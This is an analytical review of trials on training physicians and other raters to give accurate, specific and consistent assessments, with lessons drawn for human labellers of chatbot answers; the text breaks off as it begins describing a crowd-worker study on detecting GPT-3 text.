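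A much smaller study also found that training made physicians more severe. According to *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, Weitz and colleagues (2014) had 21 physicians score videos of 242 third-year medical students performing a physical examination, and compared their scores with targets set by an expert panel. Physicians who had attended a 90-minute calibration workshop four days earlier scored more severely than the others, and their scores were not measurably closer to the targets. Kogan's longer programme also made physicians more severe, but it improved at least the entrustment ratings.

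Severity can even make ratings look more accurate. If four residents belong at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient physician rates them 2, 3, 4 and 4, only the last rating is correct. If training makes the physician one level harsher, the ratings become 1, 2, 3 and 3, which are correct for everyone but the strongest resident. Yet the physician is no better at telling residents apart and still gives the best two the same rating.

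*Beyond rating accuracy*, an analysis of four studies of frame-of-reference training for assessors, found that the training helps assessors most in identifying low levels of performance. They may have learned to see faults, which weak performances have more of, but a general shift towards severity would produce the same pattern. Examining ratings of strong residents separately would help distinguish these explanations. Those ratings should stay accurate or improve if training taught raters to distinguish levels of performance, but become less accurate if it only made raters harsher.

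Greater severity could explain some of the improvement in entrustment ratings in Kogan's trial, but not the more accurate observations, since being harsher doesn't by itself make anyone observe more accurately. The improvement in ratings was modest. The trained physicians rated about 5.8 videos out of ten correctly, and the control group about 5.0. The reported p-value of 0.006 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5 to 14 percentage points for the difference, so the true gain could be as small as one more correct rating in 40. The guidelines that Kogan led in 2017, *The do’s, don’ts and don’t knows of direct observation of clinical skills*, suggest why the accuracy of these ratings is hard to improve. Supervisors find it fairly easy to recognize an outstanding or a very weak performance, but struggle with those in between, where two of the four levels lie.

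If raters become harsher on both answers by the same amount, their preferences don't change, but a checklist doesn't make people equally harsh on everything. Chatbot raters who learn to look for omissions will find more of them in a three-sentence answer than in a long one, even when the user wanted three sentences. Their labels would then favour long answers, and so would a reward model trained on them.

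### Baseline skill

Physicians' skill at judging the videos at the start predicted their skill at the end. The researchers also suggest that physicians who started with weaker rating skills may benefit most from training. The first finding doesn't imply this, because good raters could stay ahead of poor ones if everyone improved by the same amount or if nobody improved.

The researchers are right to say only that weaker raters "may" benefit most from training. To establish that they do, a researcher would have to compare physicians who started badly and were trained with untrained physicians who started equally badly. Looking only at the trained group would be misleading. If physicians can each rate half of all videos correctly, luck will typically move their scores on any ten videos by about 16 percentage points in either direction. Someone who scored 30% the first time will probably score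 nearer to 50% the second time, with or without a workshop.

If this is true, a labelling project could save money by testing everyone and training only those who do poorly. Because first scores are linked to final scores, a project with many applicants might also gain as much from hiring people who already judge well as from training those who don't.

### Dropouts, videos and the reference standard

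Seventeen of the 94 physicians, or 18%, didn't finish. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but not necessarily after some people have left. If the less committed physicians dropped out of the training while similar physicians in the control group stayed, the trained group would look better even if the training had no effect.

Dropouts could have exaggerated the difference in entrustment ratings, but they probably don't explain all of it. Suppose the 94 physicians had been split evenly, so that six left the training group and eleven left the control group, and that the six would have done no better than the average control physician. Including them would lower the trained group's result from 58.1% to about 57%. To match that, the eleven missing control physicians would have had to rate 81% of the videos correctly, which is hard to believe when those who stayed rated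 49.7% correctly.

The trial was single-blind. Physicians would have known whether they had attended a training session, so presumably the people who scored their comments were blinded. Blinding matters for the holistic scores, which depend on a reader's impression. It may have been imperfect, because trained physicians could have picked up vocabulary that revealed their training.

The videos have a known right answer, but they only show what physicians can do when they have a consultation in front of them and know that researchers will read their comments. A supervisor on a ward has patients waiting, may fill in the form hours later, and has to work with the resident the next day, all of which discourages long and critical comments. People who rate chatbots work in conditions closer to the trial's, because they judge a fixed record, usually on the spot, and never meet the model's developers.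 In this respect, the results may apply somewhat better to them than to supervisors on wards.

A harder problem is that frame-of-reference training teaches people the standard that a trial like this then uses to score them. If the training and the scripts used the same idea of a competent consultation, which would be normal for this method, the trained physicians had in effect seen the marking scheme. Some control physicians may have lost points for applying a defensible standard of their own. This doesn't matter when a labelling project needs raters to apply a written policy, because the training is meant to teach them that policy. But if the project is meant to find out what people value, the same 8-point gain might partly measure how far raters had stopped reporting their own views.

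### The length of the programme

The trained physicians attended an in-person session and then practiced online repeatedly. The trial compared this whole package with the control condition, so it can't show how much each part contributed to the effect, or whether the session alone would have been enough. It is therefore poor evidence that the brief introduction many crowd workers get is effective.

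Kogan, Conforti and Holmboe (2023) asked the 41 trained physicians about the training in four focus groups and a survey, reported in *Faculty Perceptions of Frame of Reference Training to Improve Workplace-Based Assessment*. The physicians valued practising with explicit frameworks, and said the training had helped them distinguish between residents' skill levels and see the importance of particular clinical skills. They also came to appreciate the danger of relying on proxy information, such as judging how a resident treats patients by how well she describes them afterwards. A chatbot rater who judges an answer's facts by its layout makes a similar mistake. The physicians complained mainly about the time the training took and its repetitive tasks.

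These opinions are useful for designing a course but provide little evidence of whether it worked. The physicians' sense that they could tell residents apart better fits the modest rise in correct entrustment ratings. But none of the four benefits they named suggested the additional inaccurate observations or the excessive severity. The researchers needed the scripts to detect these problems, since people who are being too strict generally feel that they are being careful.

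No other group appears to have repeated the trial by 2026. *Frame of Reference Training to Improve Learner Assessment* (Dambro, 2026) cites it but proposes shorter training for medical teachers, in a series of one-hour workshops that each cover a single skill. Departments would repeat the workshops periodically and offer them to new staff. Participants list the features of excellent performance, compare their lists with an evidence-based checklist, and practise on videos or role plays of varying quality. They then explain their ratings to one another, and the trainer points out where someone has recorded an interpretation ("learner was disinterested") instead of a behaviour ("learner did not make good eye contact").

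This plan is sensible, and its last step might reduce inaccurate observations, many of which could be interpretations of that sort. But Dambro himself describes the results of rater training in medical education as mixed, and Kogan's trial doesn't show that an hour per skill is enough. The physicians in the trial practised for longer, in two formats, and more than a third of their observations were still wrong.

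## Short workshops on written feedback in hospitals

Kogan's trial tested physicians on scripted videos. Other groups have trained supervisors and then scored the forms they filled in during ordinary work, which is a more realistic test. These studies had no script to check comments against, so they could measure whether comments became more specific but not whether they became more accurate. None of them assigned supervisors at random.

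### Five hours in a neurology department

Zanting, Witkowska-Stabel and colleagues (2013), in *Best abstracts of the NVMO conference*, studied a five-hour session requested by the neurology department of a hospital in Tilburg, in the Netherlands. Supervisors learned some theory and practised giving spoken and written feedback that described an intern's behaviour specifically, covered weaknesses as well as strengths, and included tips. Eight weeks later they met the trainer again to discuss how it was going.

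The researchers collected 40 feedback forms from the three months before the session and 40 from the three months after the second meeting.

| Share of forms containing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Specific feedback | 59% | 95% |
| Feedback on particular medical competencies | 67.5% | 97.5% |
| Points to improve | 55% | 75% |
| Tips on how to improve | 17.5% | 47.5% |

The rise in points to improve was not statistically significant (p = 0.061), but the other three changes were. Neurology supervisors at a university hospital in Rotterdam, who had no training, showed no such changes over the same periods. The last Tilburg forms date from about five months after the session, so the effect was more than a brief rise in motivation. Even then, more than half the forms contained no tip.

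The p-values overstate the evidence because their calculation assumes that the forms are independent, and forms by the same supervisor tend to be alike. Tips appeared on 12 more forms after the training than before. If two supervisors each filled in six forms per period, and both began adding a tip to every form after the training, they would account for the whole increase.

The Rotterdam comparison makes it less likely that something affecting both hospitals, such as a new group of interns, explains the improvement. But a department that asks for training is already interested in better feedback, and might have improved somewhat without the training. Every "after" form also followed a recent reminder at the second meeting, so the results can't separate the effect of the session from that of the reminder.

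### A three-hour workshop in Canada and Qatar

Nancy Dudek and colleagues, who developed the CCERR scale for end-of-placement reports, ran a three-hour workshop for 22 supervisors at three Canadian medical schools. The supervisors discussed what makes a good report and practised on examples. Scorers then scored 64 reports from before the workshop and 171 from the following six months, without knowing which were which. The average rose from 18.9 to 21.7 on the scale of 9 to 45 (p = 0.02), with small gains across the items.

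Reports score about 16 when experts consider them poor and about 24 when experts consider them average, according to Crawford, Wood and colleagues (2019), in *Faculty Development*. The afternoon workshop thus raised scores by about a third of the difference between a poor report and an average one.

However, Mooney and colleagues point out that the participants had selected themselves and that there was no control group. Dudek's team had tried to recruit one by offering some supervisors a later workshop, but only two signed up. The participants also knew that someone would score their next reports, and may have taken more care for that reason alone.

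*Does faculty development influence the quality of in-training evaluation reports in pharmacy?* (Wilbur, 2017) describes a similar workshop for pharmacists who supervise students in Qatar. The pharmacists wrote comments on videos of simulated consultations, then reviewed one another's comments in small groups using CCERR. Over the following months, their reports averaged 22.9, compared with 22.7 for supervisors who hadn't attended.

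This is weak evidence that the workshop failed. Only nine supervisors attended, and Wilbur compared their ten reports with 14 by supervisors who did not. The reported averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2.8 to +3.2 points for the difference, so a gain as large as the Canadian one is possible. Five of the nine attendees were also new to supervising, compared with eight of the 37 non-attendees, and their inexperience could have hidden an improvement.

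Wilbur also reported that both groups scored far below a sample of reports from two years earlier, which averaged 37.9. That average can't be right, because five of the nine items in the earlier sample averaged below 3, so even perfect 5s on the other four would give a total below 35. The comparison is therefore not evidence that the workshop did harm.

### Sending supervisors their scores

Wilbur attributes the result to supervisors receiving no feedback on their reports after the workshop. By then, Dudek's team had built such feedback into a programme that supervisors could follow from home. Crawford and colleagues say that each supervisor received copies of their reports, the reports' CCERR scores and a copy of the scale. Some also received a guide to writing better reports. The supervisors' reports improved, while those of a control group did not, and the guide made no detectable difference.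 Mooney and colleagues call the improvement relatively modest. They say the programme lasted six months, whereas Wilbur describes feedback twice a year for two years.

These supervisors were volunteers too. Crawford's team, which included Dudek, tested whether the same feedback, without the guide, would work on people who had not sought it. All 16 eligible orthopaedic surgeons at an Ottawa hospital agreed to take part, and 13 wrote reports in every phase of the study. The researchers gave the reports an average score of 17.6 before the surgeons knew about the study, 17.7 when they knew but received no scores, and 17.5 during the nine months when they received their scores by e-mail.

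With so few surgeons, a flat result could be a matter of too little data, as in Qatar. But their individual averages imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.8 to +1.8 points for the change between the first phase and the last, which rules out a gain as large as the workshop's. The middle phase is also informative about the Canadian workshop. If merely knowing about the scoring makes people write better reports, the surgeons' scores should have risen then, and they didn't. (Volunteers might react to being watched more than surgeons do.)

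Crawford and colleagues point to two surgeons who did improve, and suggest that they may have been more motivated. A simpler explanation is that these two had the lowest averages at the start, 9.6 and 12.8, each based on only three or four reports. Averages that low are partly due to bad luck and tend to rise without any help. The surgeon who began at 9.6 ended at 15.7, but had already reached 14.7 before receiving any feedback.

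The e-mails may have failed for several reasons. They went out at only three points in nine months, and not every surgeon received all three. Some surgeons wrote all their reports on a single day, so they had no chance to use what they had learned. Others may never have opened the message. Nobody asked the surgeons to use the scores, for example by rewriting a weak comment.

### Talks and one-hour sessions

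A hospital can reach many more people with a talk. Departments already hold regular teaching sessions called grand rounds, and *Narrative comments in internal medicine clerkship evaluations* (2025) tested an interactive session of this kind on writing better comments about students. The researchers scored 697 comments that faculty and junior doctors wrote before or just after the session. Each comment could earn up to ten points, based on how many areas of performance it mentioned and whether it gave an example in each.

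The comments were poor, averaging 1.27 points under "Areas for Improvement" and 1.53 under "Areas of Strength" over the whole sample. Only scores for the general section, which averaged 2.51, changed significantly after the session. The researchers also saw a trend towards more examples. Some of the people who wrote the later comments may not have attended, which would weaken any measured effect, but a hospital that relies on talks will also have staff who miss them.

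*What/Why/When/Where/How Framework and Faculty Development Workshop* describes a one-hour workshop for supervisors of internal medicine residents. It taught them to record a resident's strengths and areas for growth, the context of their observations, improvement over time, and what the resident should do next. Scores rose from 12.4 to 15.5 on mock evaluations but only from 13.7 to 15.0 on real ones, and fewer of the individual criteria improved on the real evaluations.

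So well under half of the gain on the mock evaluations showed up at work. The mock evaluations measured what supervisors can do with the framework fresh in mind and nothing else to attend to. Testing raters on a labelling project at the end of a training session measures the same thing, and the labels they produce a month later will probably show a smaller improvement.

Participants' satisfaction is an even poorer guide to a workshop's effect. *Preparing Effective Narrative Evaluations for the Medical School Performance Evaluation (MSPE)* (Buchanan, Strano-Paul and colleagues, 2022) describes a one-hour webinar and four workshops of 60 to 90 minutes, given to more than 680 people in American medical education. Participants at two of the workshops rated them 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5, but nobody measured what they wrote afterwards. Dudek's participants were also very pleased with their workshop,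 but their scored reports showed only a modest improvement.

### Four years, and more specific comments

The neurology department at the University of Rochester made a much longer effort. Mooney and colleagues describe four parts:

- An annual grand rounds session taught staff to use examples and constructive criticism, and showed them figures on the quality of the department's comments.
- The department removed all numerical scores from the student evaluation form and asked for specific examples.
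- Doctors who wrote many evaluations served on the grading committee for a year or two, where they saw which comments helped in judging a student.
- An annual award went to one or two of the best writers among the faculty and residents.

After four years, the researchers compared all the comments on 20 randomly chosen students with comments on 20 students from before the programme. The average NEQI total rose from 6.4 to 7.6 out of 12, and its three parts changed as follows.

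| Part of NEQI | Before | After | p-value, adjusted for who scored the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth (performance domains) | 2.61 | 2.99 | 0.241 |
| Specificity | 1.81 | 2.22 | below 0.0001 |
| Usefulness | 1.96 | 2.40 | 0.005 |

Mooney and colleagues conclude that comments became more specific and useful but did not cover more domains. They suggest that supervisors lack the time or working memory to cover more, or judge students on only a few aspects anyway.

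The finding about breadth is uncertain. The raw breadth score rose by 0.38, nearly as much as the scores for specificity and usefulness, and the difference lost its significance only after the adjustment. Five people scored the earlier comments and four others scored the later ones. Since nobody scored both sets, no adjustment can reliably separate a change in the comments from a difference between the two groups of scorers. The gains in specificity and usefulness have the same problem.

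Counts of the individual domains help to explain the breadth scores. After the programme, more comments mentioned clinical reasoning, knowledge, clinical skills, preparation, presentation skills and professionalism. Fewer mentioned the student's overall performance, which the researchers counted as a separate domain. A supervisor who replaces "a strong student" with a remark on clinical reasoning still covers one domain, so the breadth score does not change even though the student learns more from the comment.

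It makes sense that specificity would be easier to teach than breadth. Advice to give an example helps supervisors say more about what they have already noticed, but it doesn't direct their attention to anything else. If a labelling project wants comments on an answer's tone as well as its facts, it should probably teach the criteria separately or give each its own box. The hospital studies don't test either idea.

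The effects of the programme's parts are hard to separate, but the committee work can't account for most of the improvement. The committee's seven members wrote only about 8% of the evaluations, so to raise the department's average by 1.2 points on their own, they would have had to improve by 15 points on a 12-point scale. Former members would have added a little to the effect, but not nearly enough to explain the rise. Staff turnover is another possible cause, since only 17 of the 91 people who wrote the comments appear in both samples.

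### Redesigning the form

The Rochester department changed its form as well as training its staff, so it matters how much a new form can achieve without training. *Improving Narrative Feedback for Resident-Led Academic Rounds* (Courtis et al., 2023) reports a test of a very small change to a form. Doctors and others who attended case presentations by psychiatry residents in Manitoba filled in a paper form with ten rating questions and a comment box at the bottom. Halfway through the year, the researchers moved the box to the top without announcing or explaining the change.

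The researchers compared 93 of the old forms with 133 of the new ones. Fewer people left the new box empty, and the comments described more specifically what the resident had done well. But they were no more specific about what fell short or how to improve, and their average length stayed at about 17 words. Two of the researchers also filled in forms and knew about the study by the second half, which could have contributed to the difference.

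Dory and colleagues made the same change but added the prompts "Do more", "Keep doing", "Do less" and "Stop doing", and recommendations did improve. The two hospitals differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a prominent box is enough to get people to write something, but that they give advice only if the form prompts them for it. Both changes cost almost nothing. In any study that trains people and redesigns their form at the same time, an effect of the form could be mistaken for an effect of the training.

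Targets and payments can also increase the amount of feedback without any teaching. *Improving Faculty Performance in Providing Written Feedback to Learners* describes an emergency department that set targets for written assessments, let its doctors monitor their progress and eventually paid them for meeting the targets. The number of assessments rose and stayed up, but the researchers did not measure the quality of the feedback.

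### Regular meetings about students

At some medical schools, the director of a placement meets regularly with the supervisors to discuss each student. In *Regular Formal Evaluation Sessions are Effective as Frame-of-Reference Training for Faculty Evaluators*, Hemmer, Dadekian and colleagues (2015) asked whether such meetings also train the supervisors. The school they studied used a framework called RIME, which describes a student's progress from reporting findings to interpreting them, then managing patients and educating others. Supervisors hear the director apply the framework to students they know, which gives them a shared standard without a separate course.

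The researchers examined 293 comments on 49 students. Supervisors who had attended at least one meeting that year used RIME terms in 69.8% of their comments, compared with 40.4% for those who had attended none. The grades recommended by attendees also correlated more strongly with experts' grades (0.72 versus 0.47).

Hemmer and colleagues describe these grades as more accurate, but the experts had graded the students by reading the supervisors' comments. The higher correlation therefore shows that attendees' grades matched their own comments more closely. This consistency is useful to anyone who must act on a comment, but a supervisor who misjudges a student can still write a comment and a grade that agree. The correlation between the recommended grades and the student's clinical performance over the whole placement is a better test of accuracy. It was 0.63 for attendees and 0.52 for the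 others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

Attendance was voluntary, and the supervisors who came may already have known RIME better than those who didn't. The comments also included transcripts of spoken remarks. If some of those remarks were made in the meetings, where everyone was using the framework, the difference in vocabulary would be larger than in ordinary writing.

### Practice, feedback and repetition

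The programmes differed in what they asked of supervisors as well as in length.

| Programme | Practice | Feedback on the supervisor's own reports | Repetition | Comments at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zanting and colleagues, 5 hours | Written and spoken feedback | Discussion of experiences | One further meeting | Much more specific, more tips |
| Dudek's workshop, 3 hours | Examples | None | None | Modestly better |
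| Wilbur, one workshop | Comments on videos, with peer review | None | None | No clear change |
| Dudek's home programme | None in a group | Scores | Over at least six months | Modestly better |
| Crawford and colleagues, e-mails | None | Scores | Up to three times | No change |
| Grand rounds on internal medicine comments | Interactive talk | None | None | Little change |
| Mooney and colleagues, four years | Committee members only | Figures for the department | Every year | More specific and useful |

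The best result came from a programme that combined practice with a return visit, although it is also among the least well documented. Length alone doesn't explain the differences in results, since three hours of in-person training achieved more than nine months of e-mails. Feedback doesn't explain them either, since Dudek's volunteers improved after receiving much the same scores that the surgeons apparently ignored.

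The main alternative to practice as an explanation is motivation. The Tilburg department requested its training and Dudek's participants volunteered, whereas the surgeons and the internal medicine staff received theirs because of where they worked. The Rochester programme is the exception because it improved comments across a whole department, but it took four years and a new form. To separate practice from motivation, a researcher could send everyone in one department their scores and have a random half rewrite their weakest comments. Buchanan and colleagues similarly suggest that participants in future workshops bring their own comments, with the names removed, and revise them.

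A labelling project could run that experiment more easily than a hospital because it can require raters to read their feedback and revise a vague comment before they continue, which nobody could demand of the surgeons. A chatbot rater could also apply a lesson to another answer the same day. The surgeons might have had to wait weeks, since each wrote about six reports in the nine months when they were receiving scores.

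## Training doctors to give scores that agree

Medical schools use scores to decide which students pass, so a student's result shouldn't depend on which examiner gave the score. Training examiners has often failed to prevent this. Vergis and colleagues reviewed four studies of technical skills, such as suturing, and none found that training helped. Of ten studies on other skills, such as examining a patient, four found a benefit.

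Even this count overstates how well training gets doctors to give matching scores. Two of the four successes are Dudek's studies of written reports. In the third, from 1989, van der Vleuten and colleagues found that an hour of training made doctors more accurate at scoring videos with a checklist, which is different from agreeing with one another. That leaves a 2004 trial led by Holmboe as the only one of the 14 studies that might show better agreement.

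Vergis and colleagues rate the studies as poor to moderate in quality. Only four of the ten randomized studies adequately described how they assigned raters to groups. Only two of the 14 calculated in advance how many raters they needed, and one of those failed to recruit enough. So both the null and the positive results are weak evidence about whether training works.

### A four-day course and a workshop

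Holmboe's team tested a four-day course that trained doctors to use the mini-CEX (mini-Clinical Evaluation Exercise), a form for rating a trainee's work with one patient. The course combined performance dimension training with frame-of-reference training. The team randomly assigned internal medicine doctors to take the course or not, then had them rate scripted videos. Vergis and colleagues call this the only high-quality study in their review, and say that the trained doctors agreed significantly better and that the effect lasted eight months.

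Yeates, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability*, describe the same trial differently, saying the course made doctors more stringent but had little effect on the range of their scores. Their account seems more likely because, according to Vergis and colleagues, the analysis adjusted for baseline ratings. That makes sense if the outcome was how harshly each doctor scored. An individual doctor has no baseline for agreement, which is a property of a group. If Yeates and colleagues are right, none of the 14 studies shows that training makes doctors' scores agree.

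A later Mayo Clinic trial, published in 2009, also suggests that Holmboe hadn't settled the question. Its researchers knew his work, since they used his scripted cases, but their registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *faculty development to improve mini cex ratings*, describes the effect of training on agreement in mini-CEX scores as unknown.

The Mayo researchers randomly assigned 31 supervisors to attend a workshop either straight away or later. The workshop used all four types of training, with lectures, videos and discussion. Both groups rated videos at the start and again after four weeks, before the later group had any training.

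| Measure | Trained, before | Trained, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (ICC) | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Average rating | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

Agreement rose more among the supervisors still waiting for the workshop than among those who had attended, although the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.19). The workshop didn't make supervisors more accurate or harsher either, but it apparently made them more confident. Among everyone who eventually attended, including 21 supervisors from outside the randomized comparison, average confidence in using the form rose from 3.8 to 4.4 on a six-point scale.

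The same supervisors also rated real consultations, and there the ICC rose from 0.18 in the year before the workshop to 0.34 in the year after. The rise came from greater variation between consultations, while the typical size of the error in a score stayed about the same. The ratio of the variation between consultations to the error variation, which is ICC / (1 − ICC), went from 0.22 to 0.52. The supervisors may have started to distinguish good consultations from weak ones more sharply, or the consultations themselves may have varied more in the second year. There was no untrained group to compare the supervisors with.

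### Surgeons judging stitches and knots

The four studies of technical skills come from three groups of raters, because Robertson's team published two analyses of the same 47 surgeons. The team randomly assigned the surgeons to watch a frame-of-reference training video or receive no training. All the surgeons then scored videos of ten trainees suturing and tying knots, and scored them again two weeks later. In a thesis on this trial, *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar reports that training had no significant effect with any of the four assessment tools, although the trained surgeons tended to agree slightly more.

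One video is not much training, since frame-of-reference programmes normally include practice and discussion. A surgeon who watches it may understand the standard well and still apply their own when scoring.

George's team compared two versions of the training for a scale that rates performance in the operating room. Surgeons who had the immersive version matched an expert consensus on 88% of scores, and those who had an accelerated version matched it on 80%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The trial had 44 surgeons, with 34 in one group and ten in the other. This imbalance made the uncertainty of the difference about 19% larger than it would have been with two groups of 22, which reduced the trial's already low statistical power.

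In Rogers's trial, which tested a training film on rating errors with eight surgeons, the reliability of the scores was 0.80 without training and 0.71 with it. These figures are Cronbach's alpha, which describes the combined scores of a group of raters, so they overstate the reliability of individual surgeons. If there were four surgeons in each group, 0.80 corresponds to a reliability of only 0.5 for a single surgeon, and 0.71 to 0.38. Individual scores therefore had plenty of room to improve, contrary to Vergis and colleagues' view that scores this reliable leave little, but eight surgeons were far too few to detect a gain.

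The film was also a poor choice for improving agreement, because two surgeons can both avoid halo and leniency and still disagree about how loose a knot has to be before it fails.

### Accuracy can improve without agreement

Rater training has a much better reputation in work psychology. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review covered 29 studies, and Vergis and colleagues describe the effects it found as moderate. Each type of training mostly improved what it was aimed at. Rater error training reduced halo or leniency, performance dimension training reduced halo, and observation training made raters observe more accurately. Frame-of-reference training improved rating accuracy the most, and a later, larger review by Roch and colleagues confirmed this.

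Those are mainly results about errors and accuracy, while seven of the 14 medical studies measured agreement. According to their registry entry, the Mayo researchers chose their methods because they had made raters more accurate in other fields. But a method can do that without making raters agree. If the reference rating is t, the raters' average is m and the variance among the raters is s², then

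$$\text{average squared error} = (m - t)^2 + s^2$$

Training can reduce the bias examiners share without reducing their disagreement. For example, suppose a performance deserves a 5 and three lenient examiners give it 6, 7 and 8. After training, they give it 4, 5 and 6. Their average squared error has fallen from 4.67 to 0.67, but the harshest and most lenient examiners are still two points apart.

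Yeates and colleagues describe a uniform shift of this kind in Holmboe's trial. Whether it helps depends on the raters' initial scores, since three examiners who already averaged 5 would have become less accurate.

The formula doesn't explain everything, because medical training often fails to improve accuracy too. Neither the Mayo workshop nor the 90-minute workshop in Weitz's trial improved it. Training may have worked in Van der Vleuten's trial because raters using a checklist mostly record whether a student did something, which is easier to teach than judging how well the student did it.

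Raters' experience probably also affects how much training helps. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* cites evidence that training may have less influence on experienced supervisors, especially when the standard conflicts with their established idea of competence. The psychology students Rosales Sánchez and colleagues trained had presumably spent little time judging office workers, so they had fewer established ideas to unlearn.

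### Training just before the exam

Most examiner training takes place weeks or months before the examiners score anyone. Yeates and colleagues tested a shorter method, meant for use just before an exam, that uses examples of the task the examiners are about to judge. They randomly assigned 171 examiners from 12 British medical schools to this training or to a control group. The task was a student's discussion with a patient about managing asthma, scored out of 27.

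The trained examiners scored two videos, one excellent and one borderline. After each, they saw an expert panel's agreed score and the reasons for it, then discussed the differences with other examiners. The training took about 35 minutes. Both groups scored two further performances of the same task, one borderline and one good.

Training had no significant effect on how much the examiners' scores varied overall. This null result is more informative than the earlier ones, because the researchers had calculated that 64 examiners per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in variability. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

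The training did help examiners whose first scores were far from everyone else's. On the borderline performance, these outliers typically ended up 3.0 points from the group average if they had the training and 4.7 points if they didn't. Outliers tend to drift back towards the average even without training, but that would have happened in both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap. The researchers had noticed the same pattern in a smaller pilot and planned this comparison in advance, so it is less likely to be a chance pattern found by searching the data.

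Trained examiners were also more likely to fail the borderline student, which was the correct decision. Their odds of doing so were 2.1 times those of the control group (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.2). If half the untrained examiners failed the student, this odds ratio would mean that about 68% of the trained ones did. Greater severity could also have contributed to this result.

Training may not be able to remove all of the disagreement. The experts on the panel gave the same borderline performance anywhere from 10 to 21 points, and the researchers used the average, 15, as the reference. An examiner who gives it 19 is four points off the reference but within the range of the experts' scores.

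Watari's team (2023) also found that training helps weaker raters most. They divided 36 physical therapists into a trained group, which discussed videos online in two 90-minute sessions, and a control group, which only received an explanation of the scoring form. The trained therapists scored new videos more accurately immediately afterwards and a month later, but those who were already accurate did not improve. Both trials support testing raters first and training mainly those who do poorly, though a rater who disagrees with the others may have noticed something they missed.

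### Large gains without a control group

Some recent studies report much larger improvements. *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* (Frey-Vogel, Dzara and colleagues, 2024) describes training six paediatricians to judge how well residents teach a class, using a form on which raters mark each of 23 behaviours as absent, partial or consistent. After a three-hour frame-of-reference workshop, the ICC rose from 0.04 to 0.64, and exact agreement with the experts increased by 36%.

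Part of this gain was probably easy to achieve. The paediatricians had never used the form, and an ICC of 0.04 means they began with almost no agreement. Any explanation of the form might have improved their agreement, and without a control group the researchers couldn't separate that effect from the effect of the workshop.

Raters who agree can still fail to tell people apart. When the trained paediatricians scored 48 real teaching sessions, differences involving the raters accounted for 2.1% of the variation in scores, but lasting differences between residents accounted for only 2.9%. The overall reliability was 0.50. Frey-Vogel and colleagues suggest that the residents, who were all in their final years, may have been about equally good.

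Eltayar, Aref and colleagues (2022), in *Do entrustment scales make a difference in the inter-rater reliability*, studied an orthopaedic department in Egypt. When two examiners judged case discussions by personal opinion, the reliability of their scores was 0.27. It rose to 0.54 after the staff were trained and began using written descriptions of each level. On other assessments that used entrustment scales, reliability ranged from 0.68 to 0.81.

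The training and the new scales were introduced at the same time, so either could explain the change. The statistics are also inconsistent. For one assessment, the study reports a correlation of 0.98 between two sets of grades with nearly equal spreads. That should give a reliability of about 0.99, but the study reports 0.68.

### How many hours of training doctors need

*Assessment in competency-based medical education for anesthesiology* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) states that at least 8 to 12 hours of intensive training can improve the accuracy of ratings. It cites *Experiential Faculty Development to Increase the Number of Entrustable Professional Activity Assessments* (Buyck, Desaulniers and colleagues, 2024).

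That study doesn't support the claim. Buyck and colleagues ran a two-hour online workshop for supervisors at a children's hospital in Montreal, and they never mention 8 to 12 hours. They counted how many assessments 20 supervisors completed, but didn't measure accuracy. The number of assessments rose from 52 in about six months before the workshop to 73 in the same length of time afterwards.

The workshop may not have caused even this increase, because there were more residents to assess afterward. Across the department, supervisors completed about 3.7 assessments per resident in each rotation before the workshop and about 3.3 after it.

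Zhou and colleagues also misreport the Mayo trial, saying that it compared 52 supervisors and found reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.43. The researchers actually randomized 31 supervisors, and the groups' final reliabilities were 0.43 and 0.53. The figure of 8 to 12 hours needs another source before anyone relies on it.

The trials themselves don't point to any particular number of hours.

| Training | Time | Raters | Effect on scores |
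|---|---|---|---|
| Yeates and colleagues | 35 minutes | 171 | No overall change in variability, but outliers moved closer on a borderline performance |
| Van der Vleuten's trial | 1 hour | Not given in the review | More accurate on a checklist |
| Weitz's trial | 90 minutes | 21 | Harsher, no more accurate |
| Newble's trial (1980) | None, 30 minutes or 2.5 hours | 18 | No better agreement two months later |
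| Watari's trial | 3 hours | 36 | More accurate, still so after a month |
| Frey-Vogel and colleagues | 3 hours | 6 | Much better agreement, but no control group |
| Kogan's trial | 6 hours over three months | 77 | Modestly more accurate |
| Holmboe's trial | 4 days | Not given in the review | Disputed |

Kogan's programme, which Yeates and colleagues say took six hours, improved the accuracy of entrustment ratings. That is less training than Zhou and colleagues say is necessary, and Watari's team needed only three hours. Newble's examiners gained nothing from a similar amount, but they waited two months before scoring again and may have forgotten what they had learned.

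*Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* covers 20 studies and finds no consistent relationship between the length of training and its effect. In one, six raters in Tanzania improved steadily over three days of scoring role plays and discussing their disagreements, but still often marked excellent performances as average. In another, examiners who attended a three-hour workshop a week before an exam gave more varied scores than untrained colleagues. Interviews with examiners suggest that long sessions can overload them and make them less engaged.

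These comparisons are rough because the programmes differed in almost everything, not only length. A better test would keep the content the same and vary only the amount of training. Newble's team came close, but with 18 examiners in three groups they could have detected only a very large difference. A labelling project could run this test with hundreds of raters by randomly assigning them to one, three or six hours of the same exercises and having them all score the same new answers a month later.

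## Quick training for crowd workers

Many labels in AI research come from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for small payments. A project that hires workers for ten minutes each can't give them a three-hour course. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested what such workers can learn in a few minutes.

Researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to tell human writing from text by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Each worker read five passages of a little over 100 words, all from one category (stories, local news articles or recipes). They rated each passage on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated", then either explained the rating or suggested how to make the text seem more human. Untrained workers were right 49.9% of the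 time, no better than chance. Other untrained workers, who judged text from the older GPT-2, were right 57.9% of the time.

### Three minutes of practice

The researchers then recruited 1,170 new workers and put one of three kinds of training in front of the GPT-3 task:

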